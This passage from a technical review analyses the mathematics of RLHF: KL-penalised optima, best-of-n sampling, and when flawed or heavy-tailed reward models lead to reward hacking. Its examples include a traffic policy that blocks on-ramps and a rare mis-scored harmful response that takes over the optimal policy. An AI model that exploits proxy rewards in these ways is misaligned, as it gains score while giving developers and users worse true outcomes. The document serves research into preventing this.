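Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilted distribution is the only policy with the highest mean reward at its divergence, and that any policy that nearly matches its reward must also resemble it. If a policy π has no more divergence than π* and its mean reward is lower by ε, then

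KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ ε/β

This follows from the identity J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), because the policy's shortfall on the objective is at most ε. For best-of-16 with normal rewards, the shortfall is 0.15 standard deviations and the matching β is 0.52, so the policy is 0.29 nats from π*. The guarantee weakens as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, a policy could fall only 0.05 short in reward and still be 5 nats from π*.

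Win rate is another measure of success besides mean reward. It is the chance that a policy's response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 responses and best-of-n picks from n of them, the one left over is its opponent and, without ties, has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of all. They also analyse a procedure that keeps drawing until a response reaches a set reward. If a fraction w of responses reach it, the divergence is log(1/w), the win rate is 1 − w/2, and the procedure takes 1/w draws on average.

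With normal rewards and a divergence of 1.84 nats in each case, the three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Gain in mean reward (standard deviations) | Win rate | Average draws per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1.92 | 91.2% | 1, after training |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 94.1% | 16 |
| Draw until a threshold | 1.52 | 92.0% | 6.3 |

Best-of-16 has a lower mean reward than the tilted distribution but wins more often, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. If developers instead use the rank u as the reward, the tilted distribution at the same divergence wins 94.13% of the time, against 94.12% for best-of-16. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n almost optimal for win rate in worked examples, including one with three responses where the two methods gave quite different probabilities to each response. They note that the threshold method may still be preferable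 when saving computation matters more than limiting divergence.

The mean reward that best-of-n loses depends on the shape of the reward distribution. With the exponential rewards described above, the best of 16 gains 2.38 standard deviations out of a possible 3.30. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows exactly when best-of-n loses nothing. If rewards are continuous and the output is a single draw, best-of-n equals the tilted distribution if and only if rewards have a maximum and their distance below it is exponentially distributed with mean β(n − 1).

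That condition may explain a result that Yang and colleagues called striking. They generated random reference models and rewards over more than 1,000 responses, and best-of-n was never more than 0.01 nats from the optimum for any n up to 1,000. Their rewards were logarithms of probabilities. If random probabilities are generated by rescaling uniform numbers, their logarithms have almost exactly the shape the condition requires. Scores from a trained reward model may not have that shape, so the trials are weak evidence about real systems.

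Theorems about long responses give stronger results but need stronger assumptions. Yang and colleagues consider a reference model that draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and a reward that sums scores for single tokens. They show that if n grows as exp(mδ), the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove the same result without assuming independence, for the case where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward sums scores for neighbouring contexts.

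Neither theorem covers the way people use best-of-n. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws, and a 500-token response needs about 5 × 10²¹. The theorems also concern divergence per token, and total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length of the response. In addition, a typical reward model scores an answer as a whole rather than adding up scores for small parts.

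Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M. It contains the factor exp(2M/β), where β is the penalty weight that produces the chosen divergence. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a budget of 2 nats, β is about 0.1 and the bound is about 5 billion nats, which is valid but too large to be useful. The direct calculations for particular reward distributions are better evidence that best-of-n does well.

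### The price in likelihood

Splitting the KL divergence into likelihood and entropy for both the policy and the reference model gives

fall in reference likelihood = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − [ H(π_ref) − H(π) ]

If a policy's entropy falls by exactly its KL divergence from the reference model, the average log-likelihood of its responses under the reference model stays the same. If entropy falls by more than that, the responses become more probable under the reference model on average. If entropy rises, their average log-likelihood falls by more than the divergence.

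Suppose that reward and reference log-likelihood have a joint normal distribution over the responses to a prompt, with correlation ρ. Raising the mean reward by g standard deviations then changes the mean log-likelihood by ρ · g of its own standard deviations. This is the covariance rule when the covariance stays constant, and it holds for both best-of-n and the tilted distribution because both select on reward alone. For example, best-of-16 lowers the mean log-likelihood by 0.53 standard deviations when ρ = −0.3, raises it by the same amount when ρ = 0.3, and doesn't change it when ρ = 0.

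The standard deviation of log-likelihood can be many nats, mainly because responses vary in length. Each extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below one, so long answers are improbable even when every word is predictable. Suppose that lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, that each token lowers the log-likelihood by about one nat, and that the reward increases with length. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the optimal policy then produces responses whose log-likelihood under the reference model is about 190 nats lower on average. Entropy rises by nearly as much, because longer answers can vary in more ways. A small KL divergence can therefore accompany a large drop in likelihood.

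The square-root bound still limits the loss in log-likelihood if log-likelihood is sub-Gaussian, but length can break that condition too. If a model has a fixed chance of stopping at each token, the lengths it produces have an exponential tail, and so does log-likelihood. The looser bound for sub-gamma quantities then applies.

### The probability-quality trade-off

Tan and colleagues argued for a general relation between reward and reference likelihood, and their work most closely addresses whether RLHF optimises the two together. Earlier studies that they review had found that text quality rises with probability under a model of human writing until about the level typical of human writing, then falls. The usual assumption that probable text is also good therefore fails at very high probabilities. Common sampling methods rely on this assumption when they discard improbable tokens.

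Their Proposition 1 concerns a model that is exactly the tilted distribution for some reward and some β. Draw N texts from it, and let L be their average reference log-likelihood and R their average reward. For any margin ε, with a probability that approaches one as N grows,

| L + R/β + C | < ε

where C is the entropy of the aligned model minus log Z. If the sum is fixed, then a collection of texts with higher average reward must have lower average likelihood.

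The proof starts from the formula for the tilted distribution, which makes the texts' average log-probability under the aligned model equal to L + R/β − log Z. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its expected value, then shows that this average is within ε of minus the entropy, except with probability at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of a text's log-probability. If a text's log-probability has a standard deviation of 100 nats, the average over 200,000 texts has a standard deviation of about 0.22 nats.

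The argument works only if the entropy and V are finite. Tan and colleagues claim that they are for transformers, whose chance of ending a text never falls below some positive minimum. Their proof has a gap, because it bounds a sum over all texts of a given length as though there were only one such text. A bound that counts the texts properly is weaker but still shows that both quantities are finite, so the proposition holds.

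They first tested it on an artificial model with 1,000 possible strings. They drew the aligned model's probabilities at random, built a reference model from a noisy version of them, and defined the reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the two. They adjusted the noise until reward and likelihood were positively related across strings, with a rank correlation of 0.43. They then assembled 1,000 collections of 100,000 strings each, chosen to span ten bands of average likelihood. Among the collections whose average log-probability was close to its expected value, the correlation between average reward and average likelihood was −0.92.

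This confirms the algebra but adds little to it. The collections with a typical log-probability are those where L + R/β is nearly constant, so they lie near a downward-sloping line by construction. Tan and colleagues report that the median collection in this group was about 10⁸⁴ times as probable as the median collection outside it. Even so, an ordinary random draw of 100,000 strings would almost never land far along the line in either direction, so they had to create the spread deliberately.

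The Llama 2 7B test gave the correlations of −0.93 across collections and +0.38 across single texts. Its 25 settings combined five temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.5, with five ways of discarding improbable tokens, such as keeping only the 30 or 50 most probable. Higher temperatures gave text with lower likelihood and higher reward. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a set share of the probability. A 95% share gave lower average reward than a 90% share, but on their account, discarding less should have given more reward.

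The correlation of −0.93 is computed from 50,000 points, but they carry little more information than about 25 points would. Each point gives the averages for a collection of 200,000 texts, resampled from the 2,000 that one setting produced, so the averages for a setting vary by only about 0.2% of the spread among single texts. The points for each setting therefore nearly coincide, and many of the roughly 25 settings differ only in temperature. Resampling also doesn't measure how much the averages would change if one generated new texts.

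In an appendix, Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on a DPO-trained model based on Mistral 7B and found a correlation of −0.97. DPO has no separate reward model, so they computed the reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. This reward automatically falls when the reference likelihood rises and the trained model's probability stays the same. The strong negative correlation therefore comes partly from how the reward is defined, so the DPO result is weaker evidence than the Llama one.

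### Why the correlation changes sign

A relation that holds among individuals but reverses among group averages is an example of Simpson's paradox. Tan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the near-constant sum in their proposition. A simpler explanation is that averaging removes one source of variation and leaves another.

Suppose we sample texts at two temperatures. At each temperature, reward and log-likelihood both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The higher temperature lowers mean log-likelihood by 0.4 and raises mean reward by 0.2. The correlation across all the texts pooled together is 0.47, because the shift between temperatures is small compared with the variation among texts. If we instead average 200,000 texts at a time within each temperature, the variation among texts almost vanishes, leaving only the shift between temperatures, and the correlation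 between the averages is very nearly −1.

### Whether the trade-off must appear

Proposition 1 covers only texts sampled from the aligned model in the ordinary way, so it does not by itself imply a trade-off between temperatures. Raising or lowering the sampling temperature changes the distribution, and the sum L + R/β settles at a different value. Lowering the temperature always raises that sum or leaves it unchanged, because it favours texts that are more probable under the aligned model.

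The earlier three-answer example with reversed rewards shows that the trade-off can be absent even when the proposition holds exactly. At the exact optimum for β = 1, mean reward is 1.81 and mean log-likelihood is −0.65. Lowering this policy's temperature to 0.5 raises both, to 1.97 and −0.53, and increasing it to 2 lowers both, to 1.54 and −0.87.

Tan and colleagues separately argue that if a sampler only discards tokens, and discards the same ones before and after alignment, then applying it to the aligned model is equivalent to applying it to the reference model and tilting the result. Temperature is different because it raises the aligned model's probabilities to a power, which rescales the reward term along with the reference likelihood. Raising the temperature therefore weakens the preference for high reward as well as the preference for high likelihood.

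This makes their observation about temperature more surprising than they suggest. At an exact optimum, raising the sampling temperature can increase mean reward only if answers with higher reward tend to have much lower reference log-likelihood than other answers to the same prompt, with an average covariance below −Var(r)/β. Either the Llama model's answers had this pattern, or training had not brought the model to the optimum. The correlations they report don't show which. They also measured quality only by the reward model's score, so people might not have preferred the text sampled at higher temperature.

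We can conclude even less about training from the proposition, because it applies only at a fixed β. Training with a smaller β produces a different optimum, with a different entropy and Z, and so a different constant. In the reversed example, optimising more strongly by halving β raises both mean reward, from 1.81 to 1.93, and mean log-likelihood, from −0.65 to −0.56. The sum L + R/β is still constant within each model, as the proposition requires, but it is 1.16 for the first and 3.30 for the second.

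A direct test of whether RLHF raises or lowers likelihood would sample responses to the same prompts from the trained model and the reference model, then compare their likelihoods under the reference model. It would repeat this at several values of β, use the same sampler throughout, and report length and entropy.

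## Theorems about flawed reward models

Whether training on a flawed reward model improves true quality depends on the model's errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality and extreme ones are rare enough, a smaller β always gives a higher true reward. If the errors depend on quality, the true reward can rise and then fall as β shrinks. If extreme overestimates are too common, a policy can score arbitrarily high without getting any better. Either failure can occur even when the average error is small.

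### Errors unrelated to quality

For a single prompt, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error. Suppose that under the reference model X is normally distributed and independent of V. The weight that the tilted distribution gives each response then splits into two factors:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

Since V and X start out independent, exp(V/β) changes only the distribution of V, and exp(X/β) changes only that of X. The true reward at the optimum therefore has exactly the distribution it would have with a perfect reward model and the same β.

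Raising the error still uses some of the KL divergence. If the true reward V is also normal, with standard deviation τ, and the error X has standard deviation σ, the optimum raises V by τ²/β and X by σ²/β on average, at a divergence of (τ² + σ²)/(2β²). When τ = σ, half of the apparent gain is real, and the true reward rises 71% as much as it would with a perfect reward model at the same divergence. This ratio equals the correlation between U and V.

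As β falls, the true reward rises without limit, or towards its maximum if it has one. The covariance rule extends this to independent errors of any shape, as long as Z is finite. As 1/β increases, the true reward changes at the rate

Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X)

Independence makes the last term zero, and tilting preserves independence, so the rate is never negative. This model therefore cannot produce the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed.

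### What a downturn requires

The true reward V falls only when Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V) among the current policy's responses. This means the error X must drop, on average, by more than one point for each extra point of true reward.

Correlated normal errors can't explain a rise followed by a fall either. Tilting a joint normal distribution moves its means but leaves its covariances unchanged, so the true reward either rises forever or falls from the start, depending on the sign of its covariance with the proxy reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found the same dependence with a different model of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, the mean true reward of the responses kept grows like m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that a is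 greater than b, so a + c is positive.

A downturn after an initial rise can therefore happen only if the relation between error and quality changes as the policy moves. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three outputs, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model also responds to a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores slightly higher than the best. The reference model produces them with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.93 because the overrated output is so rare. Training at first moves probability from the second output to the first, and mean acceptability rises from 0.78 to about 0.88. Once the second output has almost vanished, training mainly moves probability from the first output to the third, and mean acceptability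 falls towards 0.40.

Errors in a reward model can also be harmful when they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the true reward V is standard normal. The reward model is exact for responses with V above 1 or below −1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre responses in between. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours mediocre responses whose scores are inflated by noise. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true reward, but working through the example gives 1, the top of the mediocre band. Either way, the average is bounded, whereas a perfect reward model would raise it without limit. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the average true reward rises to 0.46 as β falls to about 1.2, drops to 0.43 near 0.7, and then rises slowly towards 1 as β falls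 further.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues' main results concern extreme errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(t·x) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, but normal and exponential distributions are not.

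Their Theorem 1 states that if rewards under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it. Pick a constant c and a high threshold t, and rescale the part of the distribution above t so that its total probability is c/t. That part contributes at least t · c/t = c to the mean. It adds at most

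(c/t) · log( 1/P(U > t) )

to the KL divergence. For a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) is eventually smaller than any multiple of t, so this cost vanishes as t grows.

For example, suppose the reward U satisfies P(U > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the mean reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the reward were standard normal, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to one in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

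Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and each text corresponds to one sequence of tokens, so a policy that chooses tokens one at a time can reproduce any distribution over texts. The construction only has to multiply the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another.

Theorem 2 extends the idea behind the square-root bound to every light-tailed quantity. The quantity's mean returns to its reference value as the KL divergence goes to zero. Applying Theorem 2 to the true reward and Theorem 3 to the proxy gives the result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but a true reward no better than the reference model's. Their true reward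 is not much worse either, because these policies stay close to the reference model. For example, by the square-root bound, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can shift the mean of a true reward that is sub-Gaussian with scale s by at most 0.55s.

The formula for the exact optimum also fails when the tails are heavy. For every x, Z is at least exp(x/β) · P(U > x), which grows without limit as x increases, so Z is infinite for every β, however large. The tilted distribution therefore doesn't exist, and the objective has no maximum because, for any amount of reward, some policy gains it with almost no penalty.

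A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and Z is finite. A similar problem remains in practice, because a response with reference probability p that scores R points above the others gets most of the probability under the optimal policy once R/β exceeds log(1/p). If p is 10⁻²⁰ and R is 1,000, this happens when β is below about 22. With heavy tails, rewards outgrow every multiple of log(1/p), so at any β some rare response gets most of the probability.

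Theorem 4 is the positive result: if V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U is continuous, the true reward at the optimum goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem also needs V and X to be independent, a condition given in the accompanying text but not in the theorem statement. The factorisation above gives a short proof and shows that the theorem needs somewhat lighter tails than Kwa and colleagues' definition requires. For example, an exponential reward with mean s counts as light-tailed, but its Z is infinite for any β up to s, so no optimum exists as β approaches zero.

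### Selection and capped divergence

Besides the KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues analyse a procedure that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, and heavy-tailed errors can make it fail too. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the mean true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then almost always the result of one extreme error, which is unrelated to quality.

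The outcome can be worse when the error depends on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the true reward G is exponential with mean 1 and, given G, the chance that the error exceeds x is exp(−G·(x^k − 1)) for x above 1, so large errors are more likely for bad responses. Among responses with an error above m, the mean of G is 1/m^k, so selecting for high scores pushes the true reward towards zero, its minimum. A larger k makes the error's tail lighter but the decline faster. A lighter tail helps when errors are independent, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the damage.

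*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises research in which selection stays useful as long as the true reward has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, selection becomes useless and can then become harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected responses can vanish even while the true reward rises. This happens when the two rewards are jointly normal, because selecting above a high threshold leaves little variation in the proxy. It does not happen under a KL penalty, because tilting a normal distribution leaves its correlation unchanged. A falling correlation is therefore an unreliable sign of overoptimisation unless one knows how the responses were selected.

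Theorem 3 proves that bad policies with high objective values exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues concede that an RLHF run could instead increase both reward and divergence, and perhaps true reward with them. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Their reason is a toy argument rather than a theorem, in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. More severe exploits increase KL divergence, so the policy must reduce it elsewhere to stay at the target. Exploiting less often would give up part of an enormous reward, while lowering the quality of ordinary responses would reduce reward only slightly.

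### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models of the time, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama test is more relevant because a language model is a more realistic reference distribution than random tokens.

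A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring texts directly, using a gradient-based method developed for attacks on chatbots. The best text scored 2.24 on Starling but had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in mean reward. (The gain would be 0.019 if the base reward had the sign shown in the paper's calculation.) For normally distributed rewards, the square-root bound allows a gain of more than five standard deviations at that divergence. The exact optimal policy would also give the text negligible probability at any β above 0.002.

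This is good evidence that the particular text is harmless, but weaker evidence about the tail, since a better search might find something easier to exploit. Light-tailed scores also suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, because the true reward and the error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely. A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi were still calling for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

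Developers can avoid the problem by bounding the reward, which keeps Z finite. But a bound can misrepresent what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with a clipped reward, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A bound also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In the three-output example, acceptability falls even though all scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

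Light tails also do not explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, and suggest that optimising for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Open reward models may instead have heavy tails that the search missed, or OpenAI's may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain RLHF's success.

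### What a correlated proxy guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour, without requiring independence or light tails. In one example, a traffic simulator, self-driving cars should reduce commuting times and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely and cars on the ramps never arrive. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

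Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1

If g is the policy's gain in proxy reward, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [ g − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

The proof uses the difference U − ρV, with both rewards standardised. Under the reference policy, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to another policy can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The gain in U minus ρ times the gain in V is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. The proof assumes that the new policy produces only outputs that the reference policy can also produce.

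For the three-output example, where ρ is 0.93, the exact RLHF optimum gives the following values, with gains in standard deviations.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Gain in proxy | Gain in true reward | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.005 | 1.77 | 22.2 | 0.93 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| 0.002 | 4.58 | 98.5 | 1.09 | −2.50 | −2.62 |

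The guarantee turns negative at about the point where training starts to do harm, but it is this accurate only because, with three outputs, a correlation leaves little freedom in how the two rewards can differ. If both rewards are normal and ρ is 0.9, the guaranteed gain at the RLHF optimum peaks at 0.48 standard deviations, at about 0.55 nats, and is negative beyond about 1.4 nats. With independent errors, the true reward would keep rising past 1.4 nats, reaching a gain of 1.8 standard deviations by 2 nats.

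The guarantee can also differ between policies with the same KL divergence. With these normal rewards, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats and a guaranteed gain of 0.66. The tilted distribution at 1.84 nats has a higher proxy reward, but its guaranteed gain is −0.87. Best-of-16 can multiply a response's probability under the reference model by at most 16, whereas tilting can multiply the probability of a high-scoring response by any factor.

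Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise the guarantee as weak against an adversarially chosen reward and calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation ρ:

gain in true reward ≥ ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

The true reward is the sum of a part proportional to the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The policy's shift away from the reference has total size √χ², and the component that produces the proxy gain has size g. By Pythagoras, the remaining component has size √(χ² − g²), and in the worst case all of it lowers the uncorrelated part. In the three-output example, this worst-case bound equals the actual gain in every row.

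The new bound is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but the two change sign at the same point, where g = √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). They therefore certify the same policies as improvements and differ only in how much improvement they guarantee. Training on the new bound can still lead to a different policy. Liu and colleagues report that their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected, since they trained for the worst case. For responses that the reference policy never produces, the worst-case reward has no lower limit.

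### Limits of the guarantee

For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. In these cases, much of the proxy's variation comes from situations where the agent has only one available action. Something similar can happen with chatbots, because the correlation is defined over all prompts together and the zero point of each prompt's scores is arbitrary. For RLHF, the correlation within each prompt is more informative.

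Laidlaw and colleagues use their bound to argue that RLHF should penalise chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. When a response becomes 1,000 times as probable, its contribution to KL divergence is proportional to log 1,000, or about 6.9, while its contribution to chi-squared divergence is proportional to 1,000. Methods for learning from limited preference data use chi-squared penalties for a related reason.

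They tested the two penalties in RLHF with a smaller reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the true reward to 9.16. At the best setting for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. Some penalty was clearly necessary, but the difference between the two was smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. They did not train on the larger reward model because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

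For systems that act over many steps, it matters more whether the penalty compares actions or states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on action probabilities, whether it uses KL or any similar divergence, can guarantee improvement in every such environment. They instead penalise divergence from the reference policy in the states the system reaches. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold longer conversations.

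### Low error and high regret

Developers don't observe the correlation ρ directly, but a low prediction error implies that it is high. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, argue that even a very accurate reward model may be unsafe to optimise, because low error does not ensure low regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

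For example, suppose that ordinary responses have normally distributed true rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores them perfectly. One harmful response has a true reward of −10 but a score of +10, and the reference model produces it once in a million responses. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.0004, and the correlation between its scores and the true rewards is above 0.999. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the harmful response 1.3% of the time, and the mean true reward rises from 0 to 0.86. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces it 98.5% of the time, and the mean true reward falls to −9.8.

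A test on held-out comparisons would almost certainly miss the fault, because the harmful response appears in about two of every million pairs. Making the reward model more accurate on average doesn't remove the risk. For a given mean squared error ε, the score of a response with reference probability p can be off by as much as √(ε/p). As p shrinks, this error grows faster than β · log(1/p), which is roughly the score advantage a response needs to dominate the optimal policy. So for any fixed ε and β, a rare enough response could ruin the policy.

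If the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least p, a reward model with mean squared error ε can't misscore any response by more than √(ε/p), and the policy loses at most twice that amount on the true objective. This loss goes to zero as ε does, but the guarantee is of little practical use because p can be extremely small. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so guaranteeing its score to within 0.1 would require a mean squared error below 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

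A limit on divergence is more practical. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million, a limit of 1 nat on KL divergence allows the policy to write it up to about 9.5% of the time, while a limit of 1 on chi-squared divergence allows only about 0.1%. In the example above, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would also have indicated a possible loss of about 9.8 at β = 0.5, but only if one knew the correlation to four decimal places. A sample of a few thousand labelled responses would probably contain no example of the harmful one, so the estimated correlation would be exactly 1.

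### Which assumptions are realistic

Independence gives the strongest guarantee, since it holds at every divergence, but is the least plausible assumption. For example, a reward model that overrates long or confident answers makes errors that depend on the features people care about. Light tails are more plausible for the models tested, but without independence they only rule out unlimited reward at negligible divergence. The correlation assumption is the easiest to check, by asking people to rate a sample of the reference model's responses, but it guarantees little once a policy concentrates on responses that were rare in that sample.

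*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless developers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. It also proves that, for any positive number of bits and under a further condition, some proxy improves on present performance if a KL penalty constrains the agent enough. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, guarantees that a useful proxy exists, but does not guarantee that developers have trained one or can tell how strong the penalty should be.

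Restricting the policy's distance from the reference model blocks good changes as well as bad ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead proposes steering the policy towards regions where the reward model is accurate, however far they are from the reference model. It argues that, under some assumptions, sharp peaks in the training objective correspond to sharp peaks in the proxy, where the reward model predicts human choices less well, so training should favour flatter optima. The argument fails if the reward model is wrong over a broad region, for example if it overrates all long answers, because those errors need not form a sharp peak.

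Another approach is to look for signs of reward hacking during training. AISI suggests training two reward models on separate sets of features and asks whether a sudden divergence between their gradients predicts hacking. This test could catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors that both learned from the same mistaken human judgements.

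## Guarantees from limited preference data

A reward model fitted to n comparisons is uncertain about responses that the comparisons represent poorly. Theorems about RLHF use this uncertainty to bound how far the trained policy can fall short of a good one. The bound shrinks to zero as n grows if the data cover the good policy's responses and the reward model can represent the true reward. It shrinks fastest for the KL-penalised objective, but the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially in 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

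### Regret, realisability and coverage

Let π_c be a comparison policy, usually the best one available, and π̂ the policy learned from n comparisons. A typical theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data,

value of π_c − value of π̂ ≤ ε

where ε depends on n and δ. The left side is the regret. If the learner collects new comparisons as it trains, theorists add up the regret over all T rounds.

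Some papers define "value" as the mean true reward, and others as the full RLHF objective J, computed with the true reward. Under J, the best policy is the tilted distribution π*, and by the identity used to derive π*, the regret of a policy π̂ is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). A policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward can therefore have positive regret on J, even though its mean true reward is at least as high as that of π*.

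Realisability is the assumption that the reward model can represent the true reward function. It usually comes with the assumption that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If labellers consistently overrate long answers, more comparisons only narrow the reward model's uncertainty around the wrong score.

Coverage measures how well the data represent a policy's responses. If the labelled responses come from a distribution μ, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Some theorems use the average of this ratio under π instead, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π from μ. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage for pairs of responses, by multiplying the two responses' ratios, because comparisons reveal only differences in quality.

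For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and A is one point better. All the comparisons come from an older model that never writes B. The reward model has to extrapolate B's score from other prompts, and it happens to score B one point above A. The reference model writes B 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for these scores writes B 99.6% of the time and loses almost a full point of true reward. More comparisons from the older model would not help, because the coverage coefficient of any policy that writes B is infinite.

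If the comparisons came from the reference model instead, about 2% of the pairs for this prompt would contain both responses, and enough data would correct the score. The coefficient would be 100 for the policy that always writes B and 1.01 for the policy that always writes A. Uniform coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy that training might choose, whereas single-policy coverage requires one only for π_c. Single-policy coverage is much easier to satisfy because the data must include examples of good responses but not of every kind of bad one.

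### Pessimism

A learner can get by with single-policy coverage if it optimises a lower estimate of the reward. Suppose the data guarantee that the true reward r(y) lies between L(y) and L(y) + w(y), where w(y) is large for poorly covered responses. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximises the average of L. Its true reward is at least its average L, which is at least the average L of π_c. So

E_c[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ E_c[r] − E_c[L] ≤ E_c[w]

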